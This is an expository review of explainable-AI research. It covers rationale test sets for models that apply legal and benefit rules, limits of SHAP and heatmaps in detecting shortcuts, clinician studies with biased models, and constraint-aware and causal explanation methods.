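In 2023 Steging and colleagues applied all four steps to the Article 6 tree. They generated 5,000 training cases from it, trained a network to predict the verdict from the 32 facts, and averaged the results over 100 runs. They scored the networks with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which counts the correct yeses and noes ($TP$ and $TN$) and the wrong ones ($FP$ and $FN$):

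$$\text{MCC} = 100 \times \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

A perfect model scores 100, and one that guesses scores about 0. The coefficient is a better measure than accuracy when one answer is much more common than the other. For example, a network that correctly judged all 112 imputable acts in the tort test but only 5 of the 16 non-imputable ones would have an accuracy of 91% and a coefficient of 53.

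For each of the five issues in the tree, they built a test set of 5,000 cases in which the other four issues hold. The tailored training set was the same size as the original, but each case with a negative verdict failed on exactly one issue.

| Test set | Score after original training | Score after tailored training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 99.49 | 99.90 |
| Issue 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Issue 2 | 99.80 | 100.0 |
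| Issue 3 | 93.09 | 98.34 |
| Issue 4 | 99.99 | 100.0 |
| Issue 5 | 94.94 | 99.08 |

The first issue depends on a single fact, and the second and fourth each require three facts to be true. The networks learned these three issues from the original data. The third and fifth issues are more complicated, and training on the tailored set closed about four fifths of the gap to a perfect score on them. Performance on ordinary cases also rose slightly, so the trade-off seen with the hospital benefit is not inevitable.

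Steging and colleagues next damaged the training data in three ways. When they varied the size of the training set from 10 to 40,000 cases, the tailored version always did better, and its advantage was greatest with few cases. This held even where the original network performed poorly, which suggests that the method's first step is too strict in requiring good performance before going on.

They then flipped some of the facts in the training cases between true and false but left the verdicts unchanged. The tailored set gave better results on ordinary cases when fewer than about 30% of the facts were wrong, and on the issue tests up to about 40%. At 50% the facts are effectively random, and neither network could learn anything. The paper's conclusion that tailoring helps "regardless of the amount of inconsistency" therefore goes too far. The conclusion is more reasonable in practice, because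 30% would mean about ten wrong facts in every case file, and few real collections have that many errors.

Finally, they replaced some of the facts with 0.5, halfway between false and true, to represent missing information. The tailored set did better at every level of missing facts they tried, until all the facts were missing. They point out that real errors and gaps are unlikely to be scattered at random. For example, a court is more likely to leave out facts that have no bearing on the case, and a change in the law would alter verdicts but not facts.

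In all three experiments only the data were imperfect, because Steging and colleagues used the full tree to decide which issue each tailored case should fail. Experts with a full tree could generate ten thousand cases, so they would not need to rely on ten, and Steging and colleagues acknowledge that the tree alone would outperform the networks. The experiments are good evidence that tailoring can work when the case data are imperfect, but they do not test what happens if the experts are missing a condition.

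### When the expert building the test is missing a condition

A rationale test set can give very misleading results in that situation. For example, the official who has never heard of the contributions rule might build a test set for age. She makes every claimant married to the patient, present in the UK, low in capital and at a suitable distance from the hospital. She fills in the five contribution entries at random because she believes they are irrelevant. Only 6 in 32 of her claimants will have enough contributions.

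Now she runs a perfect model on this set. It correctly refuses everyone who is too young, but it also refuses most of the claimants who are old enough, and she counts those refusals as errors. If 42.5% of the claimants are old enough, as in the proper age set, the perfect model's score is

$$0.575 + 0.425 \times \frac{6}{32} \approx 0.655$$

or about 65%. In the replication, the networks trained on 50,000 ordinary claims scored between 60% and 65% on a correctly built age set because they really had failed to learn the condition. From the score alone, she could not distinguish a perfect model from one of these. If she went on to retrain the perfect model on claims labelled in this way, she would be teaching it to ignore contributions.

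All her mistakes were in claims where she expected an award. She was right whenever she expected a refusal because the claimant was too young, even though she did not know the full rule.

### What one known condition can test

The full rule is $K \land U$, where $K$ is the condition the expert knows and $U$ is the rest of the rule, which she does not know. A claim that breaks $K$ should be refused regardless of $U$, but if a claim meets $K$, the right answer depends on $U$.

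This gives her a test that needs no other knowledge. She takes a claim that the model has approved, changes it so that it breaks $K$, and submits it again. For instance, she raises the claimant's capital from £500 to £8,000. The model must now refuse the claim. If it still awards the benefit, it has made an error, whatever other conditions she has yet to learn about. This holds even if the original award was wrong.

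It matters that she starts from approved claims, because if the model has already refused a claim, it will probably refuse the altered version for the same reason, and she will learn nothing about capital. If the model approved the original claim, a refusal after the change must be due to the change. Approved claims in effect satisfy every other condition the model applies, so she can use them without knowing the complete rule, which Steging and colleagues needed to build such claims.

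The test can also be much more sensitive than ordinary testing. The model that ignores age made about six errors on 2,400 claims. If the official takes the 1,200 good claims from that set and changes each claimant's age to 30, the model will wrongly approve all 1,200.

The reverse test cannot find errors. Suppose the model has refused a claimant with £8,000 in capital, and the official lowers that figure to £500. The claimant may not have paid enough contributions, so a second refusal may be right and an award may be wrong. She can learn that capital affects the decision, but not whether either answer is correct.

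If the model refuses a previously approved claim after the change, its decision depends on the altered fact in that claim, but it may not use the right limit. A model with a capital limit of £6,000 would pass the test at £8,000 and fail it at £3,001. An official who is unsure of the exact limit can still use values that are certainly too high, but she will miss errors near the boundary. She also cannot generalise from one claim, because the model might apply the limit to men and not to women. If 300 randomly chosen approved claims all pass, she can be 95% confident that the model would fail fewer than 1% of such tests, since $0.99^{300}$ is about 0.05. This result applies only to claims like the ones she drew and changes like the ones she made.

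Some alterations are harder to interpret. To break the age condition for a woman of 62, the official could change only her sex. The model should then refuse, since a man of 62 is too young. But if an unknown condition also depends on sex, the model might refuse for that reason without applying the pension age, which would hide the fault. An award would still be wrong, whatever the unknown condition. The official can reduce this problem by also breaking the age condition in another way, such as lowering the woman's age to 58. Lowering it to ten would be a poor choice, because no ten-year-old with a full contribution record will ever apply.

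Software engineers use a related technique, called metamorphic testing, for programs whose correct output nobody knows. They run the program on two related inputs and check that the outputs are related as they should be. For example, a tester may not know how many flights a search should find, but adding a price limit must never increase the number. Two of the checks from the previous section work this way. Changing a claimant's hair colour must not change the decision, and raising the capital must never turn a refusal into an award. The official can run both checks without knowing the right decision for either version of the claim. Breaking a necessary condition is slightly different, because she knows that the altered claim should be refused. She uses the original claim only to make sure that nothing else would have caused the model to refuse.

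One known condition should also be enough to build a modest tailored training set. The official could copy approved claims, change the copies so that they break $K$, label them as refusals, and add them to the original training data. Those labels are correct whatever the unknown conditions are. She should break the condition by varying amounts, since a network that sees only copies with £8,000 may learn to refuse claims with that figure but not those with £3,500. She would also have to check the network again on ordinary claims, given what happened to some of the larger networks above. Steging and colleagues did not try this, because their tailored sets drew on every condition in the rule.

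A program that learns rules may be easier to correct in this way than a network. Steging and colleagues describe one that treated an award as the default and searched for sufficient reasons to refuse, and they suggest that this may work better than checking that every requirement is met. An expert who knows only the capital limit could add it to such a program's reasons to refuse without changing the others. But this program had also missed the contributions rule, and adding the capital limit would not have stopped it from awarding benefits to people who had never contributed.

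## Comparing explanation outputs with what experts know

The official can alter claims and resubmit them only if she can run the model as often as she likes. Experts more often make a simpler check, in which they see which features have the highest scores in an attribution and ask whether those features ought to matter. This check requires only a list of relevant features, the weakest of the six forms of knowledge described earlier. The official suspects a wrong rationale if hair colour gets a high score, and an incomplete one if age gets a score near zero.

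### The right features and the wrong rule

Steging, Renooij and Verheij tried this check in *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI* (2021) on the hospital-benefit networks, whose faults they already knew from the rationale test sets. They used SHAP to score the features on 500 ordinary claims, averaged the scores, and plotted the 20 highest-scoring of the 64 features. They also examined 120 LIME explanations, which did not contradict the SHAP results.

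The networks trained on 2,400 ordinary claims would have failed the official's check. Sex and patient type did not make the top 20, and distance scored about the same as the irrelevant features. She would have been right to worry, because these networks did no better than chance on the distance test set.

The networks trained on 50,000 ordinary claims had done badly on the age and distance test sets, yet their plot looked fine. Every relevant feature except sex had a high score, and the irrelevant features had low ones. The networks trained on 50,000 single-failure claims had done well on both test sets, and the clearest difference in their plot was that sex ranked above the irrelevant features.

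Steging and colleagues point out that sex matters only for people aged 60 to 64, so even a perfect model should give it a low average score. A model that ignores sex altogether would also give it a low score, so the low score is not enough to show that the faulty networks are faulty. The official could learn more by averaging the scores over claimants aged 60 to 64 only, but she would have to know the age rule to think of it.

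Explanations of single claims are just as hard to interpret. One test claim came from an 84-year-old woman who lived 74 miles from the hospital and whose spouse was an out-patient. A network trained on 50,000 ordinary claims correctly awarded her the benefit, and both tools gave low scores to sex, patient type and distance. Sex should score low here because she is past the qualifying age for either sex, but patient type and distance matter to every claim, so their low scores are suspicious.

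A high score shows that a feature matters but not how the model combines it with others. Take the hospital condition on its own, and suppose that half of the patients are in-patients and, independently, half of the claimants live within 50 miles. One model applies the condition correctly. Another has it exactly backwards, and pays people who live far from the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or close to it if the patient is an out-patient. With no facts about the claim, the expected output of either model is 1/2. Bringing in the patient type alone leaves it at 1/2, and so does bringing in the distance alone. Only the second fact to arrive moves the output, to 1 or 0. Averaging over the two orders gives each fact a SHAP score of

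$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \left(\pm\tfrac{1}{2}\right) = \pm\tfrac{1}{4}$$

with a plus for an award and a minus for a refusal. Both models award half of the claims, so their average scores are identical, even though they disagree about every single claim. The official could tell them apart by looking at individual decisions, such as an award to an in-patient's spouse who lives 200 miles from the hospital. But she would then be checking the decision against the rule, and the scores would add nothing.

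### What no reading of the scores can recover

Perhaps a cleverer way of reading the scores would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for a large class of attributions it cannot be relied on to do so. Their theorem covers any method with two properties. The scores must add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over some set of comparison cases:

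$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

If the model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, each feature's score must also depend only on its own contribution. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slope of the model's output along a straight line from a comparison case to the case being explained. The theorem does not cover LIME or methods that use only the slope at the case being explained.

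The basic problem appears even in a model with one feature. Suppose claimants' capital is spread evenly between nothing and £10,000, and the model's output is a number between 0 and 1. Model A gives everyone 0.5. Model B gives 1 to people with no capital, and its output falls steadily to 0 at £10,000. Both have an average output of 0.5, and both give 0.5 to a claimant with £5,000. Her capital's score is her output minus the average, so it is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 under both models, even though model A ignores capital and model B depends entirely on it. Her capital would also score 0 under a third model whose output *rises* steadily from 0 to 1 as capital increases.

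Bilodeau and colleagues show that this can happen to any claimant. Choose any score for a feature and any behaviour of the model near the case, and there is a model that has both, because one can bend its output for distant cases until the average comes out right. Now suppose the official has some method of deciding from the scores whether a model is sensitive to capital. Let its specificity be the probability that it correctly clears an insensitive model, and its sensitivity the probability that it correctly flags a sensitive one, each taken for the worst model of its kind. Then

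$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

She could do equally well by tossing a coin.

The theorem applies only when the feature takes more than a few values, which excludes yes-or-no facts such as whether someone is married. It also requires that some comparison cases lie outside the range she is asking about, and that the type of model be flexible enough to take the required shape, as neural networks usually are. As a worst-case result, it shows that the scores alone cannot guarantee a right answer, but they may still work well on the networks people actually train.

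Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They tested whether explanation methods could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and the slope-based methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images no method clearly beat chance. So the methods that the theorem doesn't cover can fail too, and nobody can know beforehand when they will work.

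Some researchers draw the kind of conclusion that the theorem rules out. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues quote researchers studying clinical trials who took SHAP scores near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the trial's survival measure.

As a remedy, they propose changing the feature and running the model again. If the output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs can show, with over 90% reliability, whether changing ten features by 5% moves the output by more than 1%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, but a handful should be enough for a single feature. The altered claims in the previous section apply the same idea, but there the official also knows what the answer should be.

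According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Two equally accurate models may rely on different features from a correlated pair, so a ranking that is faithful to one model will be wrong for the other. An expert who approved the ranking for last year's model would therefore still need to check the ranking for this year's.

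### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The official's list of relevant features could still be useful if explanations alerted her to problems she had not thought of. Image classifiers are a good test of this because they often learn *shortcuts*, features that predict the label in the training data but do not justify it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) planted shortcuts in three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and identifying dog breeds. One shortcut was a hospital tag pasted onto the hand X-rays of all children below puberty. The others were vertical stripes and a slightly blurred background.

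They then checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. A model counted as faulty if adding the shortcut to an image from another class changed its answer to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time for every shortcut. They therefore knew what each model relied on, which inspectors of real models do not.

For each model they produced heatmaps, which are image attributions that colour the most influential pixels. They scored the similarity of two heatmaps, where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. These are the results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays, with four heatmap methods.

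| Method | Faulty model, tagged images: match with the tag | Sound model, tagged images: match with the tag | Untagged images: similarity between faulty and sound model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

In a tagged image, the explanation highlights the tag even when the model ignores it, though somewhat less than when the model uses it. A radiologist who knows that hospital tags are a common shortcut and sees the tag highlighted might therefore demand the repair of a model that has nothing wrong with it.

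The last column is meant to imitate an inspector who does not suspect the tag and looks at untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert her. By their own scale, though, three of the four methods produced maps for the faulty model that were only weakly similar to a sound model's. I doubt this difference would help her much in practice, because she would need a sound model to compare with, and a map of an untagged image cannot point to a tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, using a different measure to argue that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts.

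The blurred background was harder still. None of the heatmap methods revealed it reliably, even to someone looking for it.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, a method in which the user supplies examples of a concept, such as images with stripes, and measures how strongly the model's output depends on it. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the team tested for them, but it missed the blur. It raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. When the team tested only other concepts, the results for faulty and sound models were too similar to tell apart.

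Finally, they asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Participants who saw only the faulty model's predictions gave it a median of 4, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts. Those who saw an explanation but got no warning gave it a 3. Of the warned participants, only the TCAV group rejected it, with a median of 2.

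The paper calls the explanations ineffective when participants are not warned. That is slightly harsh, because unwarned participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the sound model 4 and the faulty one 3, though they did not reject the faulty one.

For this check, the expert needs a list of relevant features and a list of features the model might wrongly rely on. Whoever collected the X-rays may be better able to supply the second list than a radiologist, because they are more likely to know that one hospital's images carry a tag. *Mask of Truth* notes that many methods designed to find such biases also rely on prior knowledge of the bias.

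### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

The participants in that experiment were judging dog breeds. In a randomised study published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians would do better at diagnosing patients. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be the cause. According to The Hospitalist, the clinicians saw two patients without AI, then six with a model's predictions, and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

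Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased model. The biases concerned elderly and obese patients, among others (*An Exploratory Study*). About half of the clinicians also saw an image-based explanation. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

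| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model lowered accuracy substantially, and the explanations did not clearly reduce the harm. Their estimated benefit was 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have made accuracy slightly worse or undone more than half of the harm. The result does not show that explanations are useless or harmful. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall in accuracy with explanations while arguing that they can be counterproductive, but accuracy fell further without them.

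In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to convey. That is difficult when the model relies on something like age, because a heatmap can mark a patch of lung, but no single place on a chest X-ray shows that the patient is 85.

The problem seems to persist in more recent studies. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), physicians saw one correct and one incorrect diagnosis with each of several kinds of explanation. About half trusted the incorrect ones, and heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses. The best format combined a box around the suspicious area with a written report, but 32% of the diagnoses made with it were still false and 20% were partly false. The ranking of the formats is uncertain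 because each was tested on only two cases, but the overall rate of misplaced trust is hard to dismiss.

Explanations may add little even when the model is mostly right. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies with clinicians, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the model's predictions. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but this gain was not statistically significant.

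In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists examined heatmaps from a model for diagnosing a muscle disease. They complained that the highlighted areas were too broad or in the wrong place, and five said they fully distrusted the model. From their knowledge of anatomy, they could tell that something was wrong, but not whether the fault lay in the model or in the heatmaps. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) notes that some heatmaps barely change when researchers replace the model's learned weights with random ones, so heatmaps can be at fault.

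Distrust reported on a questionnaire may not carry over into practice. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes earlier research in which clinicians said they were sceptical of a model's advice but relied on it anyway.

### How two dermatologists found questionable features

Experts have had more success with a different kind of explanation, which uses altered images instead of heatmaps. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) audited five programs that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes, including two smartphone apps. For each program, the researchers trained an image generator to alter a photograph of a skin lesion until the program changed its answer, while keeping the picture realistic and close to the original. This produced pairs of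 nearly identical pictures, one classified by the program as benign and the other as malignant.

Two dermatologists independently went through thousands of such pairs without knowing which picture was which. They first said which picture looked more like melanoma, then described every difference they could see, using their own words rather than a fixed list. An attribute that appeared mostly in the "malignant" pictures presumably pushed the program towards that answer.

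All five programs relied heavily on how dark the lesion was, as dermatologists do. But the dermatologists found that some programs also responded to hair, the texture of the surrounding skin, and how pink the whole picture was. To check the effect of pinkness, DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colour of 20,260 images and ran the programs again. Pinker images made one program more likely to classify lesions as benign and another more likely to classify them as malignant, consistent with the pairs. A change of lighting or camera could have the same effect. The researchers could not confirm most of the other attributes in this way, because no reliable technique exists for changing only, say, the pattern of pigment in a lesion.

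The pairs also show the direction of an effect. The program ModelDerm was trained only on ordinary photographs. On images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, it treated *darker* lesions as *less* likely to be melanoma. An attribution would have shown only that pigment mattered, and a dermatologist checking it against a list of relevant features would have accepted it.

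Nobody had planted shortcuts in the skin programs, so nobody knows how many the dermatologists missed. Their results therefore don't show that they could find shortcuts where Adebayo's participants could not. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that people may overlook patterns peculiar to AI, and that the method reveals little about features that rarely appear in the images. The dermatologists also had far more time and material than a clinician who has one heatmap for one patient.

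Agreement with the experts was not a reliable guide to quality. Scanoma, one of the smartphone apps, gave the answers that best matched the dermatologists' impressions of the pairs, but other programs were better at identifying melanoma.

The dermatologists also could not always say whether a feature was a mistake. Some programs responded to brown spots on the skin around the lesion. Such spots can be a sign of past sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma, but no established guideline for diagnosing melanoma mentions them. A program that relies on them may have learned a shortcut or found a useful clue.

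## Correcting an explanation while leaving the model unchanged

Expert knowledge most clearly helps correct a bad explanation of a good model when the explanation makes an exact claim about the model, because a computer can then check that claim.

### Sufficient reasons and background constraints

A *sufficient reason* for a decision is a set of facts about the case that guarantees the model's output whatever the other facts are. It must also be as small as possible, in the sense that removing any one fact would break the guarantee. A decision can have several sufficient reasons of different lengths. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) sets out the theory for models with yes-or-no inputs. If $v$ is the case and $f$ the model, the facts about the features in $X$ guarantee the output when

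$$\forall x:\ \bigwedge_{i \in X} (x_i = v_i) \;\rightarrow\; f(x) = f(v)$$

In words, every possible input $x$ that agrees with the case on the features in $X$ gets the same output as the case.

"Every possible input" includes inputs that no real person could produce. A background constraint, written $B$, removes them:

$$\forall x:\ \Bigl[\,\bigwedge_{i \in X} (x_i = v_i) \land B(x)\Bigr] \;\rightarrow\; f(x) = f(v)$$

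Suppose a model grants a benefit to people who are over 60 and retired, and the official wants to explain an award.

| Over 60 | Retired | Model's decision | Possible if every retired person is over 60? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Award | Yes |
| Yes | No | Refusal | Yes |
| No | Yes | Refusal | No |
| No | No | Refusal | Yes |

Without a constraint, neither fact is enough by itself, so the only sufficient reason is "over 60 and retired". Under the constraint that every retired person is over 60, the third row is impossible. All the remaining retired people get the award, so "retired" becomes a sufficient reason. "Over 60" is still not sufficient, because the model denies the award to people who are still working at 65.

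If some people retire at 55, the constraint is false and so is the shortened reason. A retired 55-year-old who reads it will expect the benefit, but the model will deny it. He would have known from the longer reason that he was too young.

*Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) has a similar example, in which a model chooses students for interview. One student gets an interview because she took courses P and A but not L. Nobody may take A without P, so the explanation can leave out P.

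To find a sufficient reason, a program can start with all the facts of the case and try removing them one at a time. After each removal, a logic solver searches for an allowed input that matches the remaining facts but gets a different output. If it finds one, the program puts the fact back. This method requires translating the model into logic, which requires access to its internals, so an official who can only submit claims and read the answers cannot use it.

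### Finding constraints in the data

The retirement constraint came from someone's knowledge or belief about when people retire. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) instead extract constraints from the training data. Their program sets aside the outcomes and, for each feature, searches for if-then rules that predict its value without exception. From a few rows of US census data, for example, it learns that every husband and wife is married.

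They tried this on 24 public datasets, in 62 versions that differed in how finely they divided the numerical features. An exhaustive search found about 2,100 rules per dataset, and on new cases the average rule held 99.1% of the time. But the formula assumes that all the rules hold at once, and if 2,100 rules each fail on 0.9% of cases, the average case breaks about 19 of them. The failures probably cluster in a minority of unusual cases, for which the guarantee does not hold.

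A given explanation may need only some of the rules. Yu and colleagues identify these by removing the rules one at a time and keeping a rule only if the explanation fails without it. This helps an expert with incomplete knowledge, because she only has to say whether the rules behind this explanation are true, not how all the features are related.

Adding the constraints shortened explanations considerably. The table shows the average number of facts in the shortest sufficient reason before and after, for three kinds of model. The neural networks were small, with weights that could take only two values.

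| Dataset | Lists of if-then rules | Sets of decision trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 7.46 → 3.65 | 5.02 → 2.84 | 7.51 → 3.00 |
| COMPAS | 5.65 → 3.74 | 3.91 → 3.09 | 4.40 → 2.79 |
| Lending | 5.30 → 4.30 | 1.99 → 1.80 | 4.36 → 2.49 |
| Recidivism | 9.51 → 5.58 | 6.04 → 4.04 | 7.01 → 4.01 |

In the most extreme cases, explanations shrank from 17 facts to 2. Yu and colleagues define interpretability as conciseness, so these figures do not measure whether readers understood the shorter explanations better.

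Explanations of what would have *changed* a decision get longer. Suppose a model predicts a high income for anyone who is married, and a separated man's census record lists him as "not in family". Changing his marital status alone would flip the prediction. If the rules include "every man who is not in a family is separated" and "every husband is married", however, his marital status and his family relationship have to change together. For the neural networks on the census data, the average length of the shortest such explanation rose from 1.40 facts to 2.15. The longer explanations are better, provided the rules are true, because they describe changes that could happen.

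Yu and colleagues also used the constraints to evaluate other explanation tools. They took the features that LIME or SHAP credited with pushing towards the decision and checked whether those features guaranteed it. They did the same for Anchor, which explains a decision with an if-then rule. These are the percentages of explanations of the neural networks that passed.

| Tool | Without constraints | With constraints |
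|---|---|---|
| LIME | 8.2 | 47.9 |
| SHAP | 58.9 | 95.0 |
| Anchor | 6.6 | 70.1 |

The explanations are the same in both columns. Without constraints, a single impossible counterexample, such as an unmarried husband, is enough to fail an explanation. A tool may therefore score poorly more because of the test than because of its explanations.

SHAP's 95% is less impressive than it looks, because longer explanations pass more easily: adding a fact can never break a guarantee. In the full results, most of the explanations that passed were much longer than necessary. The test is also slightly unfair, since neither LIME nor SHAP claims to produce sufficient reasons.

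### Scores that respect causes

Experts often know that one feature influences another without knowing how all of them are connected. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, found a way to use this knowledge in attributions. Instead of averaging over every order of arrival, as SHAP does, Frye and colleagues keep only the orders in which known causes arrive before their effects. The score of feature $i$ becomes

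$$\phi_i^{(w)} = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\bigr]$$

where $\pi$ is an order of the features, $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of features that arrive before $i$ in that order, and $w(\pi)$ is the order's weight. The permitted orders share the weight equally and the others get none. An expert who knows nothing about causes permits every order, which gives the usual SHAP scores. If she knows only that age comes before retirement, she excludes the orders in which retirement arrives first and leaves the rest alone.

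The effect on the scores can be large. Suppose that half of all claimants are retired, that these are exactly the claimants over 60, and that a model pays everyone who is retired without using age. The output is 1 for a retired claimant and 1/2 on average, so the scores for retirement and age must add up to 1/2.

| Calculation | Score for age | Score for retirement |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, treating the features as independent | 0 | 1/2 |
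| SHAP, using the real relation between them | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Asymmetric, age before retirement | 1/2 | 0 |

By design, the asymmetric scores give all the credit to age, a feature the model never uses. Once we know the claimant's age, we know that she is retired and that the model will pay her, so learning that she is retired adds nothing. The scores describe how facts about people lead to decisions, partly through the model and partly through the world outside it. An official who wants to know which boxes on the form the model uses needs the scores that treat the features as independent.

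Frye and colleagues applied their method to a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. They specified only that age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight features, such as education and marital status, in the causal order. Sex had a fairly small SHAP score but the largest asymmetric score, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which help predict income. This rough causal knowledge was enough to reveal an influence that the SHAP scores had spread over several features.

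Reversing the order gives a test for discrimination. Frye and colleagues generated artificial university admissions data in which 62% of men and 38% of women got in, but only because more women applied to the more competitive department. In a second dataset, men also benefited from referrals that did not appear in the records. The admission rates were almost the same, at 64% for men and 36% for women. They trained a network on each dataset and calculated the scores with department placed before gender, so that gender got credit only for what department did not explain. Gender's score was zero for the first network but not for the second. Ordinary SHAP scores did not distinguish the two networks, because gender's score was generally nonzero for both.

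The test assumes that the choice of department is a fair influence. Gender would still score zero even if the university had steered women towards the competitive department. Someone who knows the university has to judge whether the influence is fair. Frye and colleagues warn that incorrect causal knowledge cancels the method's benefits, and they recommend that a domain expert verify every causal relationship before anyone uses it.

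A related method, causal Shapley values, requires more knowledge. According to *shapr* (2025), which describes software for both methods, users of either can group features whose order they do not know. For causal Shapley values, they must also specify whether the features in each group are confounded, meaning that something outside the data influences several of them, and experts may well not know this.

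### Advice when the causes are uncertain

People who are refused often care less about the reasons than about how to get a different answer. Suppose a bank's model lends to anyone whose salary and savings add up to at least £50,000, and it turns down a woman who earns £30,000 and has £10,000 in savings. The obvious advice, to earn £10,000 more, is exactly right only if her savings stay the same, and a change in salary can affect them. If she would save a quarter of any raise, £8,000 is enough. If the better job is in an expensive city and moving there uses up £2,000 of her savings, a raise of £10,000 leaves her £2,000 short.

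In both cases salary influences savings, so an expert who knows only this cannot say which advice is right. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, proved that nobody can guarantee such advice will work without knowing the true equations linking the features. They therefore look for advice that is likely to work. One method uses many possible equations, weighted by how well they fit the data, to estimate what would happen to this particular person. It assumes that influences missing from the equations add random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. The other method makes no assumptions about the equations and uses the average effect of the action on similar people.

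For the bank's applicant, a raise of £12,000 would work in either case. It is harder to get than £8,000, but she is less likely to be refused again after getting it. In their experiments, Karimi and colleagues found that their method gave more reliable advice than methods that ignore the uncertainty. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey, reports that those experiments used synthetic data. Real applicants may be harder to advise, because the average effect on similar people can differ from the effect on any one of them.

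### Letting experts shape the neighbourhood

Tools such as LIME make altered copies of a case, many of which are absurd, such as a voyage on which a ship's lowest speed is higher than its median speed. Cappuccio, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating human knowledge for explainable AI*, let experts influence which copies, or neighbours, the tool uses. They worked with LORE, which runs the model on the neighbours and trains a decision tree to imitate the model's outputs. The tree yields one rule for the decision and others for what would have changed it.

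They added two kinds of constraint. *Hard constraints* exclude impossible neighbours, such as the ship above. *Soft constraints* make some changes more likely than others. In one case study, the model classified the movements of fishing vessels off north-west France into categories such as trawling and anchored. In the other, the model predicted COVID-19 levels in Spanish provinces from earlier levels of infection and mobility. The soft constraints there favoured gradual changes over sudden jumps. The researchers also had ChatGPT and Gemini write programs that generate neighbours from descriptions of the domain.

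For the vessels, the expert-shaped neighbours were much closer to the original case than random ones, with an average distance of 2.2 compared with 119. On the COVID-19 data they were slightly further away. They also resembled the training data less than the random neighbours on both measures. Cappuccio and colleagues' figures therefore only partly support their conclusion that domain knowledge made the neighbours more realistic.

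They had expected better neighbours to lead to better explanations, but they report that this did not happen. One of the rules was roughly "if infections were not at level 3 two weeks ago and not at level 4 six weeks ago, the level will be 3", which would not convince an epidemiologist. They attribute the problem to tools like LORE, which look for the shortest way of separating the outcomes and cannot represent how the features depend on one another. They call realistic neighbours "necessary but insufficient" for explanations that match human reasoning. The study is decent evidence that realistic neighbours are insufficient, but it did not test whether they are necessary.

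Even the claim that the expert-shaped neighbours produced shorter rules is doubtful for COVID-19. The rule printed for the expert-shaped neighbours has eight conditions, compared with ten for ChatGPT's neighbours and only five for real neighbouring cases. The published tree sizes do not match these rules either. The tree for the expert-shaped neighbours is reported to have two leaves, which is too few to produce a rule with eight conditions.

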